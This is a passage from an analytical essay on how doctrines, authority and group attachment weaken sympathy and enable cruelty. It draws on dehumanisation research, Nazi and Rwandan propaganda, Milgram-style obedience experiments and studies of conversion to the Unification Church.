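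## Doctrines that narrow who receives sympathy

The policemen who felt sick at Józefów had to overcome that feeling, but with different beliefs they might have felt less of it. A man who thinks his victims do not suffer as he does may feel no distress when he hurts them, in which case the first of the four steps never happens. If he thinks they deserve to suffer, he may also feel no pity, as Edwards expected of the saints in heaven, or he may feel some but consider justice more important.

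### Sympathy for outsiders

People tend to feel less for outsiders even without a doctrine that encourages it. In 2010 the neuroscientist Grit Hein and colleagues studied empathic responses (distress or concern at someone else's suffering) in sixteen male football supporters in Zurich. They asked the men what they felt, recorded their brain activity and observed whether they helped. Each participant watched another man receive painful stimulation, knowing whether that man supported the same club or a rival one. The participant could then take on half of the other man's pain, watch a football video instead, or keep watching him suffer.

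*The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* summarises a study in which a fellow supporter's pain produced more activity than a rival's in the left anterior insula, a region that also responds to a person's own pain. The bigger this difference was, the more willing a man was to share a fellow supporter's pain rather than a rival's. A rival's pain produced more activity in the right ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, and this activity predicted that a man would not help the rival. Sixteen people are too few for a precise estimate. Both regions are also active in many other situations, so a scan cannot establish that anyone enjoyed the rival's pain. The men's choices are easier to interpret because helping meant taking on some of the pain themselves.

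In 2011 the psychologist Mina Cikara and colleagues scanned the brains of eighteen committed fans of the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees, two rival baseball teams. The ventral striatum responded when the rival team did badly, and the fans with the strongest response said they would be more likely to heckle, threaten or hit a supporter of that team.

Baseball fans have learned their rivalries over many years, so Cikara and other colleagues later put strangers into invented teams and set them in competition. Participants felt less sympathy for opponents' everyday misfortunes, which were unrelated to the contest, and took some pleasure in them. A comparison with people who belonged to neither team suggested that this bias came more from hostility to opponents than from special warmth towards team-mates. The bias was just as strong after participants heard that the other team had fallen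 behind, but it was weaker when the teams seemed less cohesive.

Even a written label can change how the brain responds to another person's pain. In *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance*, Vaughn, Savjani and colleagues (2018) showed people a painful event happening to a hand labelled with a religion. The brain response was larger when the label named the viewer's own religion. But supporters who feel little sympathy for a rival do not usually want him dead, so a lack of sympathy alone cannot explain a massacre.

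### Three accounts of what a doctrine adds

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off self-condemnation without giving up their moral standards. He described eight of them:

- Moral justification: Himmler told his generals that they had killed out of love for their people.
- Euphemistic labelling: German officials wrote "special treatment" when they meant killing.
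- Advantageous comparison: Major Trapp reminded his men of the bombs falling on Germany.
- Displacement of responsibility: Trapp also told them that the order came from above.
- Diffusion of responsibility: a policeman who stood in the cordon during a deportation could tell himself that he had done only a small part of it.
- Disregard or distortion of the consequences: a railway official could timetable the trains without asking what happened to the passengers.
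- Dehumanisation: a Rwandan radio station called Tutsi cockroaches.
- Blaming the victim: a torturer tells a prisoner that he could stop the pain by talking.

People can invent most of these excuses on the spot, but a doctrine gives all its followers the same ones in advance. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and colleagues asked students to punish other people's bad decisions with electric shocks, which were not real. Students who overheard an assistant call these people "an animalistic, rotten bunch" chose stronger shocks than students who heard them praised or heard nothing about them. But the remark insulted them as well as comparing them to animals, so the students may simply have disliked them.

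Other writers treat dehumanisation as the main explanation, though they disagree on what it is. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks perpetrators believe their victims look human but have a subhuman essence. The psychologists Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske define dehumanisation as a failure to consider another person's mind. In both accounts, recognising a person as human normally restrains violence, and dehumanisation removes that restraint.

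In their 2014 book *Virtuous Violence*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most people who commit violence feel that they ought to. Their examples include brothers who kill a sister to restore the family's honour, gangs defending their territory, and voters who support the death penalty. On this account, a killer need not see his victim as less than human. He may feel sympathy and consider it his duty to overcome it.

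These accounts make different predictions about how a killer sees his victim. If dehumanisation removes a restraint, he should see the victim as having less of a mind. If he is punishing the victim, he should see someone who could have acted otherwise, and who can feel the punishment and understand the reason for it.

### Tests with strangers, money and punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, ran five experiments to separate these predictions. They called violence instrumental when people knowingly harm someone to get something else, and moral when people harm someone they think deserves it. They measured dehumanisation by asking how capable the victim was of planning, feeling pain, loving or hating.

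In the first experiment, with 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (a correlation of −0.39). For murderers and enemy soldiers, how much of a mind people saw in them was almost uncorrelated with approval of killing them (−0.01). In the second experiment, 101 people answered a question about drone strikes. The correlation was −0.34 when the question mentioned the deaths of Iraqi civilians and 0.11 (not statistically significant) when it mentioned the deaths of terrorists.

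In the third experiment, 363 people rated how willing they would be to break a stranger's thumb, from 1 to 7. When they imagined doing it for $2 million, the average was 4.64 if the text called him only "a man", and 3.90 if it named him John and described him as ambitious, imaginative and insecure. When the reason was that he recruited poor young women into prostitution, the averages were 4.04 without those details and 4.13 with them. In the remaining experiments, people imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin. They saw less of a mind in him when they imagined doing it for $10 and more when they imagined it as a punishment for cruelty, though the increase was clear only when the stranger was asleep and therefore seemed to have less of a mind to begin with.

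The experiments support the distinction but do not settle it. The participants were Americans paid 25 cents to complete an online questionnaire, and the thumb-breaking was hypothetical. In that experiment, the effect of the description was not significantly greater for money than for punishment (p = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" also leaves out personal details without denying that he is human. A survey with about fifty people in each group could easily miss a modest correlation for terrorists.

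Katrina Fincher and colleagues objected that the definition was too narrow. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Valdesolo, Graham and Rai answered that these critics accepted the findings, including that people care less about harming a victim for gain when they see less of a mind in him. The two groups still disagree about what to call a killer who sees a cunning, hateful mind in someone he also calls vermin.

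### Victims as human enemies

Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, argues that killers who compare their victims to animals still see them as human. Nazi writers called Jews parasites, but in the same texts they called them criminals, swindlers and traitors, terms that apply only to humans. Hermann Esser's *The Jewish World Plague* (1939), for example, describes Jews as weeds and worms, but also as thieves and deceivers. Over suggests that animal comparisons are a quick way to convey that a group is dangerous, dirty and of low status. People also care for many creatures they consider less than human, including their pets.

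The philosopher Kate Manne draws a similar conclusion from the way perpetrators humiliate their victims, make them watch one another suffer and kill some of them as a warning to the rest. These acts make sense only if the victims can feel shame and understand a threat. The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021) quotes her doubt that recognising people as human does much to make us treat them decently. If Manne is right, campaigns reminding people that their enemies are human may do little good, because those people already see their enemies as humans who plot against them.

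Over goes too far when she cites Rai's experiments as evidence that thinking about a target's mind increases moral violence. In the thumb experiment, people were no more willing to punish the stranger when the text gave him a personality. In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) complain that Over attacks a straw man. In *Commentary on Over (2020)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) find her suggestions useful but her objections exaggerated. She does show that an animal comparison alone is weak evidence of what a speaker believes.

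Counting words in propaganda might help to decide between these views. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) studied the passages about Jews in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945, a total of 57,011 words in English translation. They counted words for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and words for agency, such as "plan" and "think". In the years before July 1941, which they took as the start of the Holocaust, experience words became less common in these passages but more common in passages from the same texts that were not about Jews. From July 1941, agency words were more common in the passages about Jews, including words for planning and malice.

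Landry and colleagues take this to mean that Jews were denied feeling before the killing started and demonised once it was under way. The decline in experience words gives some support to this reading. The jump in agency words is weaker evidence, because a similar jump occurred in passages that were not about Jews. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and most of the missing months came before July 1941. Counting words such as "hatred" also doesn't show who hates whom.

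In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) defend the idea that dehumanisation is more than dislike. They pooled 120 results covering 128,022 people, then surveyed another 3,773 people in connection with four violent conflicts. In many of the studies they drew on, participants placed a group along a row of figures rising from an ape-like ancestor to an upright human. They report that people who dehumanise a group often mean it literally, and that dehumanisation predicts support for violence beyond what dislike predicts. A further experiment with 753 Americans indicated that dehumanisation can increase that support. These findings concern the violence people say they would support, and few of the participants have killed anyone.

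They also argue that dehumanisation can make violence seem righteous. A person who believes that his enemies scheme but lack the moral qualities of real human beings may conclude that only force will stop them. That belief does not fit neatly on either side of Rai's distinction.

Himmler used both instrumental and moral reasoning in his speech at Posen. He said he cared whether Russian women digging an anti-tank ditch collapsed from exhaustion only because he wanted the ditch finished. He also claimed a moral right, and a duty to the German people, to kill the Jews, who he said wanted to kill Germans. Rai and his co-authors suggest that comparing Jews to rats may have mattered less for Nazi officials than for the German public, who only had to stop caring. Their experiments on harming people for gain make this plausible, but they did not study German bystanders.

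### Care within the group, hardness outside it

The historian Claudia Koonz argues in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that the Nazi regime offered Germans a morality that many found attractive, asking them to give up selfishness and class snobbery for the sake of the Volk, the ethnic community. In her account, much of the public propaganda before the war was more about belonging and sacrifice than about hating Jews, and many Germans found the measured racism of doctors and professors more persuasive than crude abuse. The same writings taught that each people has its own values and that a state may withdraw legal protection from citizens of the wrong descent.

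Winter Relief, the Nazi charity drive, put this code into practice. On certain Sundays families were supposed to eat a cheap one-pot meal and give what they saved to needy Germans. From 1935 the drive excluded Jews, who had to run their own. Collectors went door to door and shamed people who did not give, so the sums collected are a poor measure of compassion. But in their appeals the organisers assumed that Germans would feel for a cold, hungry neighbour, and they wanted them to.

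The historian Raphael Gross similarly argues that honour, loyalty and decency were central to how Nazis judged one another. Himmler's rule that an S.S. man owed decency only to "our own blood" fits that code.

Koonz describes Alfons Heck, a member of the Hitler Youth who watched the Gestapo take away his friend Heinz with the other Jews of their town. Heck thought what a misfortune it was that Heinz was Jewish, not how terrible it was to arrest Jews, and he later recalled accepting the deportation as just. He was sorry for his friend, but because of what he believed about Jews, he blamed Heinz's descent rather than the police.

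Doctrine sometimes fails to remove sympathy for the people it targets. Between 1939 and 1941 German doctors murdered about 70,000 disabled patients in a centralised programme. For years Nazi propaganda had presented them as a burden on the Volk, but many relatives still cared about them, and rumours of the killings caused unrest. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the murders from the pulpit, and Hitler stopped the centralised gassings that month. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced him, and doctors went on killing patients less visibly. There was no comparable public protest against the deportation of the Jews. Most Germans had no tie to the deported Jews like that of the families who had known the patients all their lives.

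### Hills and radio in Rwanda

Books and sermons reach people who may already agree with them, so it is hard to tell whether a doctrine changed what anyone did. Radio in Rwanda provided something close to an experiment, because hills blocked reception in some villages and not others. In 1994 extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government, and soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. A popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the participation in the violence the broadcasts caused.

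RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Hills block the signal, so some villages could receive the station while others nearby could not. Yanagizawa-Drott used a terrain model to predict reception for squares of land 90 metres across and calculated what share of each village had coverage. He then compared villages within the same district, allowing for each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in coverage depended largely on which hills happened to lie between the village and the transmitter. Reception was unrelated to the other village characteristics he could check.

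Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people whom Rwanda's local courts later prosecuted: about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly with militias, and about 432,000 for individual violence. When radio coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12 to 13 percent more people took part. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours had reception. Combining both effects, he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to the station. Among militias, the spread from neighbouring villages accounted for 16,000 of these people and direct reception for 6,000. A station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the result.

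Radio coverage may be a poor measure of how many people heard the broadcasts. No data exist on how many people in each village tuned in, and only about a third of households in the districts Yanagizawa-Drott studied had a radio, though neighbours could have listened together or passed on what they heard. Prosecutions are also an imperfect count of killers, since a court could accuse an innocent person or miss a guilty one. Yanagizawa-Drott tried to address this with another measure of violence from household surveys.

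The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, argued that the broadcasts mattered only because they were part of a wider campaign of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* finds this plausible and notes that a comparison between villages cannot disprove it. All the villages were in a country where the army and militias were already killing Tutsi. RTLM might have caused far fewer killings without those forces. Even if the estimate is exactly right, other causes account for about 90 percent of the participation.

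It is also hard to say how the broadcasts changed their listeners. RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches, but it also told Hutu that nobody would punish them for killing or taking property, and that anyone who refused would count as an accomplice of the enemy. A listener might have killed out of greed or fear while feeling as much for his Tutsi neighbours as before, and the terrain comparison cannot distinguish these motives from a loss of sympathy.

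Yanagizawa-Drott cites a content analysis of taped broadcasts, which found that the most common inflammatory statements included reports of atrocities by the Tutsi-led rebels and claims that Tutsi were conspiring with them. Such reports could make a listener pity the rebels' victims and want to protect his own family. He might have felt as much pity as someone in the next valley, where a hill blocked the signal, but felt it for the people he heard about on the radio.

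## Orders, responsibility and the response to another's pain

Rwandans who listened to RTLM heard for months that their neighbours were dangerous. The people in Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale had heard nothing against the man they thought they were hurting, a mild-mannered accountant whom most observers liked. In the best-known versions, most participants still gave him every shock on the machine because a man in a grey technician's coat told them to go on.

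### Milgram's procedure and its variations

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what he called a study of memory. A rigged draw always made each man the "teacher" and an accountant working for Milgram the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher tested him on pairs of words and pressed a switch to punish each mistake, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock beforehand.

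At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing more from him. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter asked him to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally that he had no other choice. If the teacher still refused, the session ended. He kept the $4.50 even if he refused, because it was payment for turning up.

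Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted that about 1 percent of people would reach 450 volts, but 26 of the 40 participants did. The other 14 refused to continue at some point between 300 and 375 volts.

Many of the men were visibly distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of them laughed nervously. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but obeyed to the end. On average, the men rated the learner's pain from the last shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Milgram concluded that participants were often acting "against their own values". Some stayed calm throughout, so not all 26 were overriding a strong feeling. One man who refused said he was going to "chicken out", and that he would like to continue but couldn't do that to a man. Like the policemen at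 Józefów, he described the feeling that stopped him as a weakness.

Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment. Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets and analysed 21 versions together. Of 740 participants, 323 (43.6 percent) went to 450 volts, but the proportion varied enormously:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
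|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 (23%) |
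| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two other "teachers" refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Milgram's figures give a rough idea of how much distress weighs against authority. When the learner cried out in the next room, 25 of 40 people went to the end. That fell to 12 when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate, and to 9 when the experimenter left the room. Holding the learner's hand down, the closest contact Milgram tried, therefore reduced obedience about as much as the experimenter's absence did. Across all 21 versions of the experiment, Nick Haslam and his co-authors found that features relating to the learner predicted obedience about as well as features relating to the experimenter.

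With 40 people in each version of the experiment, the true percentage could easily be 15 points higher or lower. Closeness also changes more than the participant's distress, because a learner in the same room can reproach him to his face and the learner's pain is harder to doubt. When someone else pressed the switch, almost all participants stayed to the end, although they heard the same cries from the same distance. They may have been just as upset, but they could think of the shocks as somebody else's doing.

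When participants chose the level themselves, only one of 40 went to 450 volts, so very few of them wanted to hurt the learner that badly. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reported that some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered when he was out of the room. They acted on their feelings as long as they did not have to confront him. These results suggest that those who obeyed were mostly overriding their feelings. There is no sign that their values had changed, but Milgram did not measure their values before and after, and a session of less than an hour is a poor test of lasting change.

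The 65 percent figure is also not a general rate of obedience. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychologists have presented human nature, cites archival research suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure in advance to get high compliance.

In 2006 the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in California. He stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, because most of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. In Burger's version, 28 of 40 people (70 percent) were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5 percent) in the Milgram version he copied. People who scored high on a questionnaire about empathic concern voiced reluctance earlier, but were no more likely to stop. In another version, participants first saw someone else refuse, and 19 of 30 still went on. Burger commented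 that seeing one person refuse had "no apparent effect" (quoted in Econlib, 2017), though he added that one person gives little information about what is normal. In Milgram's experiment, seeing two people refuse had made a large difference.

### Doubts about the shocks

Milgram reported that nearly all his participants believed the shocks were real, but an unpublished analysis by his assistant, Taketo Murata, suggests that many had doubts. Perry and colleagues (2019) found in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* that in 18 of the 23 variations Murata examined, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 200.

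PsyPost describes an earlier study of 91 conversations held immediately after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they believed the learner was not really being harmed.

If a participant believed nobody was in pain, the first of the four steps never happened, and we can't learn from his obedience whether distress can hold a value in place. If many of the obedient participants believed this, fewer people overrode real distress than Milgram's figures imply, and feeling is a stronger restraint than his experiments suggested.

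But a man who has just gone up to 450 volts has a good reason to say he never believed the shocks were real. People who are sure an experiment is fake also do not usually tremble and stutter. "Not really being harmed" could mean that the participant had seen through the deception, or that he trusted the experimenter, who said the shocks were painful but caused no permanent damage. A man who trusted this assurance might still feel distress at the cries but no longer treat that distress as a reason to stop, in which case the second step fails.

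In 1972, to remove doubt about whether the victim was really in pain, Charles Sheridan and Richard King had students give real shocks to a puppy, which yelped and howled. All 13 women and seven of the 13 men went to the highest shock level. People may care less about a puppy than about a man, but these students could see that it was suffering.

### Devotion to science

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think participants in Milgram's experiments obeyed because they identified with the experimenter and his research. On this view, which they call "engaged followership", people do harm because they think it serves a good cause, in this case science. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Alexander Haslam, Reicher and colleagues use comments that participants sent to Milgram afterwards. Many of these participants were pleased to have helped. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis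 suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, called engaged followership the most prominent contemporary theory of the experiments.

If this interpretation is right, the participants still cared about the learner but put science, which they also valued, first that evening. They would then have overridden their distress for something they believed in, as Himmler wanted his generals to do, and not just out of embarrassment or fear. But they wrote these comments after learning that nobody had been hurt, when it was easy to be glad of having helped science, so the comments are weak evidence of what they were thinking at 400 volts.

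The psychologist David Kaposi found little support for this theory in the recordings. He reports in Medical Xpress (2021) that in 140 sessions, the experimenter hardly ever tried to motivate or bully the participants. When the experimenter argued with them, they tended to leave. Kaposi thinks participants continued mostly because of the polite phrase "Please continue".

A later study by Kaposi and David Sumeghy, described in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026), also counts against devotion to science as an explanation for obedience. They used 136 recordings to check whether participants carried out the memory test properly. For each shock, the participant was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the obedient participants did this correctly every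 time. On average they broke the procedure in 48.4 percent of these sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for people who later refused. The most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not hear it and was bound to get another shock.

Someone who cared about the memory test would not have done this. But participants made more mistakes as the learner's protests grew louder, and those who quit went through fewer of these later stages, which could explain part of the gap between the two groups. The tapes also don't show why people talked over the screams. Some may have been flustered, and others may have been trying not to hear, like the father with his earplugs.

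Simpler motives may have been enough to make participants obey. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), which reports a new experiment with Milgram's procedure, reviews several of them. People think it is rude to defy an authority openly, the situation takes them by surprise, and once they have pressed the first switch they tend to carry on. A participant could obey for any of these reasons without his values changing.

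### Real shocks and the effect of an order

Milgram explained obedience by arguing that people under orders stop feeling responsible for what they do. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of a 2024 book by the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar, describes this "agentic shift" as a transfer of responsibility to the person giving the orders. Caspar has tested the idea with real, mildly painful shocks, which give participants much less reason to doubt that they are hurting someone. In her basic task, one participant can earn about five cents by sending a shock to another participant's hand. In some rounds he decides freely, and in others the experimenter tells him whether to do it.

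Caspar measures the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions, by asking people to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. People tend to judge this interval, which is always less than a second, as shorter when they act voluntarily than when someone else makes them move. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) summarises studies in which people under orders gave longer estimates and said they felt less responsible.

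Orders also reduced the empathic response. In *When the brain says “No!”*, Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024) describe earlier studies that scanned people's brains as they watched a victim's hand receive a shock they had sent. When participants had acted on an order, they showed less activity in regions associated with empathy for pain, including the insula, and in regions associated with guilt. In one of these studies, Caspar and colleagues found that participants also rated the shocks as less painful when obeying, although they knew the strength was the same.

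Milgram's participants often seemed to feel strong distress but to give more weight to the experimenter's authority. Caspar's results suggest that an order can also weaken the feeling itself. But a mild shock to the hand produces a much smaller response than a man screaming to be let out, and an order might not reduce a strong response in the same way. A brain scan also does not measure what someone values. A person who responds less to another's pain when following an order may still think it is wrong to hurt people for money.

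Obeying an order does not remove guilt altogether. Cheng, Chou and colleagues ordered 56 volunteers to press a button that started short animations, some of which showed one person hurting another (*Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, 2021). On a scale from −7 (rewarding) to 7 (very much guilty), the average rating was 4.13 for the harmful scenes and 0.97 for neutral ones. People were also slightly slower to start the harmful scenes, by less than a tenth of a second. No one was really hurt, and the guilt ratings do not include a comparison with people who chose freely. The ratings are therefore compatible with Caspar's finding that orders reduce guilt, but suggest that much of it may remain.

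### Commanders and intermediaries

In their 2022 study, Caspar and colleagues tested people who give or relay orders rather than carry them out. A participant in the scanner acted either as a commander, who decided whether the victim should receive a shock, or as an intermediary, who passed on the experimenter's decision. Another person or a machine then pressed the button. Commanders and intermediaries showed equally low responses to the victim's pain, lower than those of people in an earlier study who had delivered the shocks themselves. In a second experiment, commanders and intermediaries also did not differ in their sense of agency.

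A commander who decides to cause pain may feel the victim's pain less because someone else carries out the decision, and the person who carries it out may feel it less because he is following an order. The commander at Józefów wept and still gave the order to kill, so a weak response to others' pain is clearly not necessary for giving such an order, though it would make giving one easier.

The brain results come from only 23 people. The researchers recruited 40 but left out 12 who gave fewer than five shocks in each condition, too few to analyse. These may well have been the people whom the victim's pain bothered most. The results therefore apply mainly to people who were fairly willing to give shocks, and less to people whose empathy may have stopped them.

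### People who refused

For a long time, Caspar's method could not show how people resist an order, because adults almost never disobeyed. In pilot studies for their 2024 experiment, Tricoche and colleagues again found that nobody refused. Participants said they did not dare to disobey in a hospital. The researchers then added to the instructions that participants were not obliged to obey and that the decision was ultimately theirs.

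After that, nearly everyone refused at least once. The analysis included 56 participants, with an average age of about 24. In each of two runs, the experimenter ordered them to give 80 shocks and withhold 40. The victim was an actor, and the researchers had secretly reduced the shocks so that they made his hand twitch without hurting him. Only three people in one run and one in the other gave every shock they were ordered to give. In the two runs, 75 and 71 percent of participants refused at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock, and 14 people refused more than 90 percent of them.

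The pilot participants presumably cared about the victim as much as the later ones did. A few words from the experimenter were enough to let them act on that concern, much as most of Milgram's participants stopped when one of two experimenters told them to. This is some of the best evidence that people who obey in such experiments keep their values. It also shows how little pressure it took to stop them from acting on those values. The experimenter had not threatened them, and each refusal cost them only five cents.

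When they did give a shock, people who refused more often showed more activity in brain regions linked to empathy, guilt and understanding other people's minds. This fits the idea that feeling for the victim helps people to refuse. However, a stronger response to one shock did not reliably predict a refusal in the next round. The link comes from comparing different people, so some other difference between them, such as how seriously they take moral rules, could explain both the activity and the refusals.

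Another experiment that Tricoche and colleagues describe provides a little causal evidence. Researchers used a weak electric current to dampen activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in taking other people's perspectives. Participants in a virtual version of Milgram's experiment were then quicker to obey an order to harm an avatar. This result does not show whether the stimulation made anyone obey who would otherwise have refused.

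Officer cadets, who train to follow orders, refused somewhat less than the 56 civilians. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) gave 53 cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy the same task, with the same permission to disobey. All the cadets refused at least once. In the two runs, 62 and 66 percent of them refused at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock, and six refused more than 90 percent. Five civilians, but no cadets, often gave shocks when the experimenter had told them not to.

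The groups differed only slightly in how often they disobeyed, with group membership accounting for about 1 percent of the variation (partial eta squared of 0.01). The difference might not come from military training. Civilians kept the money they earned from giving shocks, but cadets were not allowed to earn extra income during working hours, so theirs went to a charity or association of their choice, and they could tell themselves that each shock was helping a good cause.

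The cadets' reports suggest that whether a person refuses depends on how he feels about the victim's pain, and not only on whether he notices it. Their ratings of how much the shocks hurt were only weakly related to how often they refused (a correlation of 0.18, not statistically significant). Feeling bad about sending a shock was much more closely related to refusing, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.59 in the two runs, and feeling sorry was more closely related still, at 0.54 and 0.65. But the cadets described these feelings after the task, when they knew how often they had refused, and someone who had refused many times might remember feeling worse than he had.

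## Attachment to the group as the source of pressure

Milgram's participants owed the experimenter nothing, and most would never see him again. In a commune or a village militia, the pressure comes from people whom a person loves or has known for years, and he may fear losing them more than any punishment. Whether attachment restrains someone drawn to a strange or cruel doctrine depends on which of his bonds are active and who controls them. Attachment is supposed to be an affective anchor because he usually has a mother, a wife or old friends who will object, but his friends may hold the doctrine themselves.

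### Friends first, belief later

In the early 1960s a small religious group on the American west coast expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark (1965) studied the group in *Becoming a World-Saver*. They changed all the names, but it was an early American branch of the Unification Church, whose members regard its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the Messiah. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts. Most of them lived together, handed over their wages and spent their spare time looking for more converts.

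Lofland and Stark concluded that people joined only when several conditions came together:

1. The person has felt acutely frustrated for a long time.
2. He tends to see his problems in religious terms, and not in psychiatric or political ones.
3. He has become a religious seeker, dissatisfied with the churches he knows.
4. He meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, an illness or a failed exam.
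5. He forms an affectionate bond with a member, or already has one.
6. He has no close ties outside the group, or those ties do not get in the way.
7. He spends time with committed members every day.

A person who met the first six conditions professed the doctrine, but devoted his life to it only if he also met the seventh.

Affection usually came before belief. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The missionary who brought the doctrine to America, whom they call Miss Lee, recalled that she had felt at one with Moon's message "spiritually" while she still could not agree with it intellectually. She had moved into his house because she enjoyed his company. A graduate student called Lester turned his life over to Miss Lee and weeks later was still trying to reconcile her teaching with his intellect. Three other early converts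 were housewives who lived near one another, and two more were one housewife's husband and his workmate.

Most converts had nobody outside the group who was close enough to notice what was happening. Others hid their conversion from the people who would have objected. One man was strongly attached to his mother in Germany, but wrote to her about his new faith only months after he had accepted it, and she disowned him. A soldier wrote to his family, and his mother replied by calling him a fanatic. He called this the deepest hurt he had ever experienced. Then he decided that he was sharing the rejection Jesus had suffered, and that few are chosen. He had already learned from the doctrine what such pain meant, so he did not take it as a reason to reconsider.

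One near-convert's attachment to his wife kept him from joining when his own opinions would have let him. He was a newly married student who had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee. His wife tried to accept the doctrine, but she was embarrassed to be seen at the meetings. One evening he rushed in just before prayers and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He took months to stop believing it.

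Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 of the 21 converts, and they built their model from the same people it was meant to explain. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested it on the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. They read 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper. The writers recalled an average of three personal problems each from before they joined, but surveys of ordinary Americans had found much the same problems, and converts have a reason to remember their old lives as miserable. Snow and Phillips rejected most of the model but kept the affectionate bonds and the daily contact, and thought conversion to any group highly improbable without them.

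Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies of different groups. Bonds with members mattered in eight of them. Greil and Rudy counted intensive contact or involvement as important in all ten, although their own table lists no evidence on this point from the study of Mormons. Weak or neutralised ties to outsiders mattered in only six, mainly in groups that the public despised and that asked recruits to give up their former lives. Recruits to respectable groups could keep their old friends, and joining was easier if those friends approved.

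### Counting the people who went home

Interviews with converts leave out everyone who met the group and did not join. To include them, the sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential workshops near London in 1979. The Unification Church controlled almost everything around the guests. Barker recalls in *In God's Name* that they had little chance to talk to one another without a member present, and that somebody was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. Members also flattered them. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) repeats her story of receiving a rose in San Francisco as "beautiful person of the weekend".

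About 90 percent of the guests did not join. Most of those who did left within two years, without anyone kidnapping them or arguing them out of it. Barker (2011) concludes in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. An opponent of the church might reply that four people in a hundred is a remarkable result for one weekend, given that they gave up careers and agreed to marry strangers. Both points are fair. The guests had also volunteered to come, so the proportion in the general population would be much lower.

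The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests through a similar series of workshops lasting 21 days, and got similar numbers.

| | London, 1979 (Barker) | United States (Galanter) |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the first workshop | More than 1,000 | 104 |
| Stayed on after the first two days | – | 29% |
| Joined | About 10% | 9% |
| Full-time members two years later | About 4% | – |

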